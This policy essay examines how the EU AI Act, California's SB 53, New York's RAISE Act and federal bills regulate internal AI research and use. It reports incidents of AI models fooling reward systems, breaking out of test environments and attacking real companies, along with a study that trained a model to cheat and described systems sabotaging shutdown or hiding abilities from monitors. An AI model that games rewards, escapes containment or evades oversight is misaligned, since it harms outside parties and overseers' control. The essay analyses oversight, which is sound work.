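People who trust developers to restrain themselves can cite considerable evidence from these incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped valuable work, spent heavily on repairs and published unflattering accounts of what had gone wrong, though the law may have required OpenAI to report the break-in. OpenAI's announcement also helped uncover problems at Anthropic, which then searched more than 141,000 records of past cybersecurity tests and found its three incidents. The Beijing newspaper reported that two of the affected companies did not know anything had happened until Anthropic told them.

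Anthropic had also acted before any of the known harm occurred. In February, it discarded three days of training after noticing that a model was learning to fool its reward system. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring. Anthropic took these expensive measures without a public scandal forcing it to.

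It then ran an experiment to learn whether the effort had been worthwhile. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which it could cheat, then tested it in simulations of incidents like the one in July. The model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated companies. None of the ordinary Claude models tested for comparison misbehaved as badly. A second AI model made up the result of every action, so the misbehaving model could not damage real systems. Safety researchers want to protect dangerous research of this kind, and this experiment did not require exposing outsiders to the risk.

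The April freeze did not prevent the July incidents. Anthropic admits that some of its reviewers had dismissed warnings about faulty environments as false alarms, and that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside testers. OpenAI could have stopped after the late-May signs, before anyone outside was hurt, but it carried on. Nolan recounts that a pseudonymous commentator, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the pauses but added, "Next time let's do it proactively."

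The companies also set the terms of their own pauses. OpenAI chose which work to stop, what counted as adequate security and when to start again. On September 1, it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level after all, but that its safeguards were good enough for release (OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)). Tests based on the July incident gave some support for this conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went after forbidden targets 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But OpenAI had designed the tests and judged the results itself, and it was rewriting its safety framework at the time.

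Outsiders had a limited part in checking the work. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the July incident for METR over a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, their report, notes where OpenAI had removed information important to their conclusions. They studied the models' behaviour, while OpenAI decided when to resume training and restarted its largest run two days after they published.

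Competition gives companies a reason to end pauses early. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that how long the pauses lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard it was to verify alignment internally. In February, Anthropic had dropped an earlier pledge to pause. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and two more models later that month, despite its first pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", with more preventive controls.

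The record gives fairly narrow grounds for trusting the two companies. Both were willing to stop once they understood that something had gone wrong, and OpenAI became much faster at noticing. They were worse at recognising danger beforehand and at judging when they had fixed it, and a system of self-restraint leaves both judgments entirely to them. OpenAI says it expects to pause again. Stopping after an accident is a reasonable way to learn when the damage is limited, as it was in July, but it offers little protection against an irreversible accident.

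## Where the law separates research from use

A law can take some judgments about dangerous research away from a company, but only once the law's duties apply. Under the European Union's AI Act, that depends largely on whether a model is still under development or already in use. In California and New York, it depends instead on the size of the developer and how heavily it uses the model. A bill in the US Congress would attach its main penalty to release. The hypothetical company's model is a hard case for all of these rules, because its researchers use it every day to write training code but nobody outside the company will ever use it.

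### The EU's two research exemptions

The AI Act mainly regulates "providers", which develop AI and supply it, and "deployers", which use it. It also distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model becomes part of a system when a developer adds other components, such as an interface or tools. Most duties start when a provider first makes a model or system available on the EU market ("placing on the market") or first supplies a system for use ("putting into service").

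The EU AI Act exempts research in two clauses. Article 2(6) covers a system or model if scientific research and development was the "sole purpose" for which its maker built it and put it into service. Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development work on any system or model until its provider places it on the market or puts it into service.

The Article 2(6) exemption depends on purpose and can last indefinitely, while the Article 2(8) exemption depends on timing and covers commercial work. A firm developing a diagnostic tool to sell to hospitals can rely on Article 2(8) until the first hospital gets the tool, but it can never rely on Article 2(6). According to Recital 25 in the preamble, any other AI system used for research remains subject to the Act, so a general chatbot does not become exempt because a biologist plans experiments with it.

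The Act does not define scientific research. REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, defines "scientific research and development" as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Wyber (2026) overlooks this definition in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* and writes that no EU law currently defines research in its binding articles. REACH treats product research separately, which can include pilot plants and full-scale production.

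*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memo for Apollo Research, uses REACH to work out what the AI Act might mean. It suggests two tests, scale and purpose. Training a small model to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour would pass both. Work on a company's reinforcement learning pipeline, or on using its chips more efficiently, would fail the purpose test because it serves future products.

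Neither test cleanly separates research from use, as Pistillo admits. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN is plainly scientific but also enormous. A new learning method may start as a contribution to general knowledge and end up in a company's next commercial model.

REACH also requires exempt research to take place under controlled conditions, which would matter more for safety. The EU's chemicals agency explains that conditions count as controlled if the researchers take measures to minimise or control people's exposure to the substance. A similar rule for AI would exempt research only if it were contained, but Article 2(6) has no such condition.

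The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. OpenAI meant its July tests to stay inside an isolated environment, so they would probably not have counted as real-world testing, even though the models attacked real companies. The exemption seems to depend on the test a company planned rather than on what happens during it.

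The legal meaning of "scientific research" may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a definition to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and Wyber expects the definition to become a reference point for other legislation. The GDPR's preamble already gives research a broad meaning that includes technological development and privately funded work. If courts read the AI Act the same way, more corporate research could qualify under Article 2(6), though the words "sole purpose" would still exclude a good deal of it.

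The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems but kept the wording of Article 2(6), as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Commission has acknowledged requests for clearer guidance on both exemptions, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. It singled out pre-clinical research and product development, which suggests that the demand for guidance comes more from medicine than from frontier AI.

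### When a company uses its own model

The Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Pistillo argues that a company can therefore bring the Act into force without releasing anything. Applied to the hypothetical company, the argument runs as follows:

1. The company trains and tests its model. Article 2(8) exempts this work.
2. It connects the model to its code and tools, which makes the combination an AI system.
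3. It gives the system to its staff, including some in Paris, so that they can write training code with it. It has now put the system into service for its own use in the Union.
4. Recital 97 treats a general-purpose model as placed on the market once its provider has built it into its own system and put that system into service. The duties for general-purpose models then apply.

The fourth step matters most. The heaviest duties for AI *systems* apply to a list of high-risk uses, such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure, which does not include writing training code. The duties that suit a frontier model, such as assessing and reducing "systemic risk", apply to *models*. But under Article 2, the Act covers general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market. Without Recital 97, the Act might regulate the company's system, with few duties, but not the model inside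 it.

This argument relies heavily on a recital, and recitals are not binding, although courts use them to interpret the articles. Recital 97 also contains an exception, which Pistillo quotes only in a footnote. Under this exception, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

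In January, when one researcher asked the model to check a script, the company could easily have relied on this exception. By June, work on the next model would have stalled without the old one. If the company planned to sell the new one, it would have trouble arguing that the old one was not essential to a product. The company might therefore come under the Act's model rules sometime in the spring, without having changed the old model.

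The Commission's guidelines give Pistillo some support, since their examples of placing a model on the market include one "used for internal processes". If all of the company's staff and computers were in California, it could still argue that it was not using the system "in the Union". Pistillo answers that the Act also covers foreign providers when someone uses their system's output in the EU, so sending the finished code to engineers in Paris might bring the company under the Act. No court has decided either point.

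Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the memo, calls the whole matter "an open question". Kwon and Casper also conclude that most internal general-purpose models in operational use would come under the Act, but they cite Pistillo for much of the reasoning, so their agreement adds little independent support. The reading seems fairly strong for a model a commercial developer depends on, and weak for one a few researchers are trying out. A company would have plenty of room to dispute whether the Act covers cases between those two.

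### Publishing a model with a paper

Article 2(6) protects a research system that its maker puts into service, but does not mention placing one on the market. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (Wernick and Meding, 2026) argues that academic researchers may therefore lose the exemption when they upload their work to a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face. This applies even if the download is free, because the Act covers supply "free of charge". Article 2(8) doesn't help either, because its exemption ends once a system is placed on the market.

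Suppose a university team builds a system that ranks job applicants, in order to study how such systems treat women. Article 2(6) exempts the system as long as the team uses it only for that study. The team then publishes a paper and puts a working demonstration online. Hiring is one of the Act's high-risk uses, so the team may need a risk management system, data governance, cybersecurity measures and documentation for as long as the system exists. The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is at least €15 million. The 2026 amendment delayed the rules for this type of system until December 2, 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

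AI conferences add to the conflict. NeurIPS, one of the largest, encourages researchers to publish their code and models, while the research ethics rules of another, ICML, require compliance with the AI Act. Releasing the work under an open-source licence does not always resolve the conflict, because the Act's open-source exemption does not cover high-risk systems and exempts general-purpose models from only some requirements.

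There is a good argument that Wernick and Meding are too pessimistic. A provider places something on the market only "in the course of a commercial activity", and EU guidance on product law does not normally treat occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists as commercial. A university that posts one system alongside a paper looks more like a charity than a manufacturer. Wernick and Meding reply that the Act protects fundamental rights as well as safety, and covers public authorities, so "commercial" must include professional activity in general. This reading is possible, but under it the word "commercial" would exclude very little.

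Wernick and Meding also accept that research organisations are unlikely to be a priority for enforcement. The more realistic danger is that a university's lawyers, unsure of the rules, advise its researchers not to publish. They want the Commission to say when academic publication triggers the Act, and to give researchers the same concessions as small businesses where it does.

One of their suggested workarounds could make a dangerous release harder to undo. The high-risk rules apply to systems, so a team might reduce its legal exposure by publishing only the model's weights, without an interface. A team can switch off an online demonstration that turns out to be dangerous, but it cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded. This may not matter much for a model that ranks job applicants, but it could for a very capable one. A separate set of rules reduces the problem for the most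 capable models, because it covers general-purpose models with systemic risk even when their weights are open.

### Commercial work under a research label

A company, unlike the university, might benefit from the legal line between research and use. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines "avoision", conduct that follows the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. Companies have a clear financial incentive to do this. The paper cites estimates that compliance with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, and add up to 17% to development costs.

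They suggest several ways a company could exploit the research exemption. It could move work aimed at the market into a research division, keep the results secret or patent them, and give up the exemption only when it was ready to sell. It could also avoid asking where its research ends up. Datasets meant only for research have sometimes been used in commercial products, and a company that expected this could benefit from unregulated work without ordering the transfer.

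Their historical comparison is whaling. International rules let countries kill whales for scientific research, and Japan used this exemption. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled against a Japanese programme after comparing the number of whales and the design of the research with its stated aims, rather than simply accepting that it was research. The ruling came almost four years after Australia started the case, and the following year Japan began a new programme that killed about 330 whales a year.

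Yew and colleagues chose cases like this partly because there was little record of anyone avoiding the AI Act, most of which did not yet apply. They list things a company could rationally do, but give no evidence that any company has done them. Their other example is less worrying, because several defendants in American patent cases tried to pass off commercial work as experimental use and failed.

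Companies may not need the scientific exemption. On Pistillo's reading, its words "sole purpose" exclude research that serves a product, but Article 2(8) protects commercial development, so a company only has to claim that it is still testing. It could keep a model "in testing" for a year while the model wrote most of the company's code. Pistillo would say that the company had put the model into service long before, but a regulator would first have to find out how the staff were using it.

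Together, the two exemptions can favour the wrong party. A university that publishes a modest system may lose its protection that day, while a company that keeps a far more powerful model to itself can claim protection for months. Publication deserves some scrutiny because it is hard to reverse, but a rule based on supply to outsiders will tend to miss dangers that arise before outsiders have access, like those in July.

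### California, New York and the federal bill

California's SB 53 largely avoids the question of what counts as research. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations, and puts stricter duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they protect the weights of unreleased models, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for AI company staff.

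The framework must also cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must review its risk assessments when it decides whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

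A company must follow its own framework and can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the stricter tier. Because the framework is binding, a company has some reason to promise less in it.

SB 53 does not define "extensively", so it is unclear whether the test is the number of staff who use a model, the amount of work it does or how much staff depend on it. The law also defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so developers do not have to publish the required pre-deployment report for a model that stays inside the company.

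New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its provisions on internal use are nearly identical and also leave "extensively" undefined. The main addition is a register. According to Kwon and Casper, large developers must file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years. The law applies only to models with some connection to the state, so a company could try to avoid it by doing the work elsewhere.

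Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and require developers to give the department their code, training data and model weights on request, which is far more intrusive than anything in SB 53. But the bill defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying without complying would not cover a model that stays in that custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that the bill would have no effective way to enforce its requirements for purely internal systems. This is odd, because the programme is meant to test for scheming and loss of control, both of which could happen before release.

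Since Kwon and Casper wrote in January 2026, Illinois has approved a similar bill, S.B. 315, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that runs to June 2026. The bill requires evaluation by outsiders, a requirement that legislators in California and New York had considered and removed.

Meanwhile, the federal government was trying to override such laws. President Trump's December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a national law to replace them. In June, the White House set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to models before release. According to CSIS, there was still no federal framework at that point. If Congress replaced the state laws with one that applied to models only once they were released, the clearest American rules on internal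 use would disappear.

China has also tied some of its rules to release. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI do not apply to organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China.

### One model under four laws

Suppose the hypothetical company trained its model with more than 10^26 operations and has annual revenue of $2 billion. Its researchers in San Francisco, New York and Paris use the model every day to write training code. The company has never let outsiders use the model and never will.

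| Law | Status in December 2026 | What the company must do | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with enforcement of the model rules since August | On Pistillo's reading, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and report serious incidents | Whether the exception for "purely internal processes" applies |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish and follow a framework that covers internal use, send regular risk summaries and report critical incidents | When internal use becomes "extensive" |
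| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | Much the same as in California, and register with the state | When internal use becomes "extensive" |
| Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Proposed in 2025 | Hand over code, data and weights if the Department of Energy requests them | How the department would learn that the model exists |

None of these laws gives a regulator the chance to stop the company's researchers before they start using the model, whereas the FDA can stop a first human drug trial before it begins.

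The result would change if the company had a different purpose or less revenue. If it had built and used the model only to study how models deceive people, the EU would probably exempt it under Article 2(6). California's duties would still apply, because they depend on computing power and revenue. SB 53's one allowance for this type of research is that deceptive behaviour in a test designed to provoke it is not a reportable incident. If the company instead had revenue of $400 million, it would escape California's duties on internal use, although the model would be just as dangerous.

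### Models that keep changing

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these laws. The first is their unclear scope, which makes the example hard to classify. The second is that legal checks happen at particular moments, while an internal model can change every day. A public product needs some stability because customers build things that depend on it. Inside a company, engineers can retrain a model on private code, connect it to other models or split it into several versions without announcing anything.

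They describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily in February. By March it may have quite different abilities. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the company's own framework determines which changes are substantial enough to require new disclosures. The EU's Code of Practice is better in this respect, because it lists events that should prompt an update, such as giving a model more tools. But the company is only required to act when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier safety case no longer holds.

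A company could make a large change in small steps without triggering a new assessment. Suppose each weekly update makes a model 2% better at breaking into computers, and the company treats any gain under 5% as minor. Every update would count as minor, but after 13 weeks the model would be about 29% better. A simple remedy would be to compare each new version with the last one that was fully assessed, instead of with the previous version.

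Quarterly summaries limit how long such a drift can go unreported, but the right interval depends on how fast models improve.

### What regulators cannot see

The third gap is that agencies lack information. An agency can demand documents from a company only if it knows the company has a model the law covers. For a private model, the evidence for this, such as the computing power used in training, is mostly in the company's own records. Kwon and Casper point out that under the federal bill, a company could breach its duty to take part in the programme by running a powerful internal system for years, and nobody would find out unless an employee spoke up or the company eventually released the system.

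New York's register solves part of this problem by showing the state which developers to watch, but it does not show which models they have or what those models can do. California has no register, but it protects certain employees who report dangers, which New York's law does not. A state with both a register and these protections would be better informed than New York or California.

Even where companies must report, both states receive summaries rather than the underlying test results, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either law for checking the summaries. METR's reviewers corrected Anthropic's account when they saw the examples missing from its public risk report, which an official with only a summary could not have done.

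Kwon and Casper expect EU regulators to receive a general description of a company's safety procedures for models that stay internal. Detailed reports on individual models are due only when a company places a model on the market. But Kwon and Casper also think that building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, in which case the detailed report should be due as well. Until the Commission or a court settles the point, a company could accept that it must manage an internal model's risks but deny that it must report on the model to anyone.

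Companies have a legitimate reason to resist fuller disclosure, because test results and training methods are valuable and an agency might leak them. Banking, nuclear and drug regulators already handle such secrets, so the problem is probably solvable, but an agency would need secure facilities and staff who understand what they are reading.

Kwon and Casper's most promising suggestion is to base duties on what a system does, whatever the company calls it. The law could cover a model once a company relies on it for important work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. The hypothetical model would have been covered by June. The weakness is that only the company would know when a model met one of these conditions.

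The law could also set a limit based on the total computing power a company uses to run a model. An inspector could check this more easily, but it is a crude measure of danger. A model that reformats millions of documents would reach the limit long before one that makes a few well-chosen attacks on a power grid. The limit might work better for deciding when a company must tell the regulator that a model exists, while the model's actual use determines what else the company must do.

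## Oversight that tightens as the danger grows

Graduated oversight means rules that get stricter as the expected danger of the work increases. A student training a small model would have no paperwork to file, while a company whose model could break into power grids might have inspectors on site. Few people object to this in principle. The disagreement is over how a regulator would tell the two cases apart in time, and who should set the thresholds.

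### How a graduated rule works

A complete rule has to settle what sets it off, who measures that, what the developer must then do, who checks, and when the duty ends. For the hypothetical company, it might work like this:

1. Congress chooses a trigger, such as training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.
2. The company estimates the figure before training. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of weights by the number of word fragments in the training data, then by six. A model with a trillion weights and 17 trillion fragments would just cross the line.
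3. Crossing it brings a duty. The company must test the model's hacking ability before connecting it to internal code.
4. A government agency or a licensed assessor checks the tests.
5. The duty lapses once two assessments in a row find the safeguards adequate.

The company has to keep counting operations after pre-training. If it used 8 × 10^25 in pre-training and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, it would cross the limit partway through development, perhaps after its staff had started using the model.

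Lawmakers can easily forget to say how a duty ends. A restriction may then stay in force for decades after the reasons for it are gone, as the American ban on supersonic flight arguably did.

### Four possible triggers

| Trigger | When the company knows | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Before training starts | Chip purchases, electricity use and training logs |
| Capability | After at least some training | Repeat the tests on the model |
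| Developer size | When it closes its accounts | Read the audited accounts |
| Type of experiment | When researchers plan the work | Read the plan and inspect the set-up |

**Compute thresholds** are popular because they let a regulator ask questions before a model exists. But they are based on the amount of computation used in training, and developers keep getting better performance from the same amount. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation language models need to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about an eighth as many in two years, so an equally dangerous model would fall far below a limit of 10^26.

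Distillation creates another gap, because a rule that counts only the compute used to train the smaller model would leave out the capabilities it gains from a larger one. A fixed limit can also cover too many models. As chips get cheaper, more companies exceed it with models that are no longer near the frontier.

Cost thresholds go out of date too. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of its passage, DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind R1, its leading reasoning model. Neither figure includes salaries or earlier experiments, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

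One remedy is to let an agency update the threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but the European Commission can change that figure and can also designate models below it as posing systemic risk.

**Capability thresholds** are tied more closely to the danger itself. Their main drawback is that a company can't test a model until it has built at least part of it, and by then someone could steal it or it could escape. Small tests can also miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model breaks out of its test environment in 1% of attempts. A test of 20 attempts would miss this about 82% of the time, but 1,000 agents running the same model and making one attempt each would produce about ten breakouts.

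Test results may also be unclear when they matter most. In August, OpenAI needed more than three weeks to decide whether Astra had reached the Critical level of cyberattack ability. A rule that applied whenever a company could not rule the ability out would have covered those weeks, but one that required proof would not. The broader rule would also cause some false alarms.

**Developer size** is the easiest trigger to check, since accountants already audit revenue and spending, but it is a poor guide to danger. A start-up that raises several billion dollars could have a frontier model and no revenue. Size limits are better for sparing small firms paperwork than for finding dangerous research.

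**The type of experiment** is the best basis for overseeing research. A rule could name the work that needs extra care, such as testing a model's hacking ability with its safeguards off. It would then matter much less whether a company called its work research or product development. American pathogen rules require approval for certain experiments, and biosafety levels match the containment to the microbe.

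But a list covers only the dangers somebody has thought of, so it would probably have missed the experiment that revealed emergent misalignment. The company would also classify its own experiments, and before the July break-in OpenAI misjudged which of its work needed monitoring.

Since the triggers fail in different ways, it makes sense to combine them. An agency could require developers to report any model above a fairly low compute threshold, since reporting takes little effort. Test results and the type of experiment could then determine the more demanding duties.

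### From self-scrutiny to licences

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) was an early attempt to match scrutiny to possible harm. Its central concept is "prepotent" AI, roughly a system that would change the world at least as much as humanity has and that people could not stop once deployed. Critch and Krueger argued that AI could threaten human survival without reaching human-level intelligence, so its likely effects are a better reason for scrutiny than its resemblance to a person.

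Critch and Krueger also wrote a "consideration of side effects" for each of 29 areas of AI research, because computer scientists rarely discussed the possible harm of their own work. This suggests light scrutiny for ordinary research, in the form of a written account of what could go wrong, and much heavier scrutiny for work that might lead to a prepotent system. They admit that it is very difficult to forecast whether a particular line of research will increase the risk, so researchers could often assign their work to the wrong level of scrutiny.

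Three years later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a larger role for government. It called for a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting requirements so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and a way to enforce the standards. For enforcement, it considered letting an agency penalise violations or requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model, and potentially to develop one.

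A development licence requires a company to satisfy the agency before training begins, whereas under a system of penalties the company goes ahead and is penalised for any mistakes afterwards. The chance that the harm might be irreversible is a strong reason to prefer the licence, but licensing also gives officials the power over competition that Howard warned about.

Anderljung and colleagues would apply their rules to models that could have dangerous abilities, without waiting for proof. They suggested using a very large amount of compute as a first way to identify such models, but acknowledged that better data and algorithms would make it less reliable. Their definition leaves out narrow systems, such as one that designs toxic molecules, because they thought more targeted laws should deal with them. They did not think the definition was precise enough to put into a law.

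In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors tried to solve the problem of outdated rules by proposing requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. Legislators could then agree on strict rules while the danger was still hypothetical. To protect low-risk academic research, the proposal would spare small, predictable models from bureaucracy. They also wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models and to halt it if worrying abilities appeared.

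Automatic rules depend heavily on the test that triggers them. If reaching a milestone would halt a company's most valuable project, the company has a reason to test less thoroughly or to dispute the result. Someone outside the company would therefore have to run the test, but governments have few people who can.

### Build the agency first

Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality*, published in April 2026, starts from that shortage. They like conditional rules, but they want governments to spend the next few years mainly on learning to regulate. Their proposal is "radical" in how much it would spend. They argue that if AI might transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money on preparation, even on a measure with a 95% chance of being a waste.

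Winter and Bullock would first have companies report to the government and the public, then add audits of whether each company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. They say an abandoned federal reporting rule would have required only about five companies to send one email each every few months. Hiring government staff is harder, because AI companies can pay many times a government salary. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think even the British funding is far too little.

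One objection is that an agency built to regulate will look for things to regulate. They reply that elected officials can supervise it, and that the power to collect reports and run tests is hard to abuse. They worry more about the abuse of emergency powers, and they don't recommend radically expanding them. As an example, they cite the Department of War punishing Anthropic over its positions in a contract negotiation, which they consider an apparent abuse of powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime.

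Under Winter and Bullock's plan, an agency might learn from a report that an experiment was about to go badly wrong and have no authority to stop it. Congress would then have to act within days, although Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills became law in 2023. A narrow power to halt an experiment, with a short time limit and quick court review, would fit their approach better than they acknowledge.

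### What companies promise

AI companies already apply graduated rules to themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on biosafety levels. The company promised to pause training if a model's abilities outran the safeguards for its level.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan told TIME that stopping training while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. In its new policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company also said that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards without government help.

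The company instead promised public safety goals and regular risk reports, including those METR reviewed. According to TIME, it also kept a much narrower commitment to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Critics see this as a broken promise. On November 18, signatories to a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cite the February decision. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

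Anthropic's reasoning makes sense for a company that expects its rivals to carry on regardless, but it also had rivals in 2023, when it made the promise. People value a promise to stop because it is supposed to hold even when stopping would set the company back. A threshold gives outsiders little protection if the company can remove it as its models get close. Anthropic did pause some work that summer without a standing promise, though it chose the work and the dates itself.

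Other companies have left themselves similar room. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company was rewriting that framework in September 2026. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework says the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones, but it extends safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that are very good at AI research.

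California's SB 53 requires developers to follow their published frameworks, but it would not have prevented Anthropic's change, because a company may revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If Anthropic is right that a pause works only when everyone joins, that is an argument for a rule that no company can revise on its own.

### Federal proposals that reach development

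Roll Call reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft law in June, a few days after President Trump's executive order set up the voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish and follow a safety framework. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the framework had to cover decisions about both internal and external deployment. The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, which drew strong opposition. This could have affected California, New York and Illinois, which have all enacted laws on frontier AI, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

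On July 23, the two sponsors introduced one part of the draft as a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers into three tiers, each of which adds to the duties of the one before. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, an official at AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies, praised the bill's audit provisions and its narrower limits on state law.

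| Tier | Who is in it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each model it releases, and report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Register, follow a published safety framework, pay for yearly audits, and report on internal use every three months |
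| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Have a licensed outside assessor judge whether its safeguards are adequate, at least every six months |

The hypothetical company has $2 billion in annual revenue, or $6 billion over three years if sales are steady. It would be a large developer if it had spent $1 billion on AI, but a very large one only if it had spent $10 billion. Below that amount, auditors would check whether the company followed its own framework, but no licensed assessor would have to judge whether the framework was any good. A laboratory that sold nothing would miss the revenue requirement and stay in the lowest tier however much it spent.

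The compute limit has a similar weakness. The FRONTIER Act would let the Department of Commerce raise it but not lower it. That protects small developers as chips get cheaper. But if better algorithms brought dangerous models below the limit, the department could not extend the rules to them, even though the bill requires it to choose limits that cover the models posing catastrophic risk.

Another problem is how much risk the bill would accept. An assessor must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a company expects its model to save 100,000 lives but estimates a 1% chance that it will kill a million people. The model would pass because the expected toll is 10,000 deaths, but that toll is 100 million times the expected casualties that American rules allow for a space launch. A company could justify almost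 any experiment this way by making optimistic forecasts about medicine.

The bill's strongest provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover all three tiers, so it could apply to the laboratory with no sales. Any order would have to state the criteria for lifting it and, where possible, what the company could do to fix the problem. An assessor who found such a risk at a very large developer would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary.

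None of the four laws compared earlier would give an agency that power over the hypothetical company's researchers. But the FRONTIER Act would still let the researchers start without permission, and the Secretary would need to learn of the danger in time to stop them.

The **AI Kill Switch Act**, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the same day, sounds tougher but covers less research. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power to slow or shut down systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security give that order only after an incident. A system that sabotaged a shutdown instruction or hid an ability from its monitors would count as an incident, even if it caused no damage.

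The bill covers a company only if it offers the technology to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The technology must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. The bill would exempt the hypothetical company's unreleased model and any system that its operator used only for academic or non-commercial purposes, however capable it was.

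The AI Kill Switch Act also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This protects researchers who provoke bad behaviour to study it, but the July break-in began in a test. The government could argue that a test stops being structured once the models leave the controlled environment, and a company could argue that it is still structured. A better exclusion would cover only tests whose effects stayed inside that environment.

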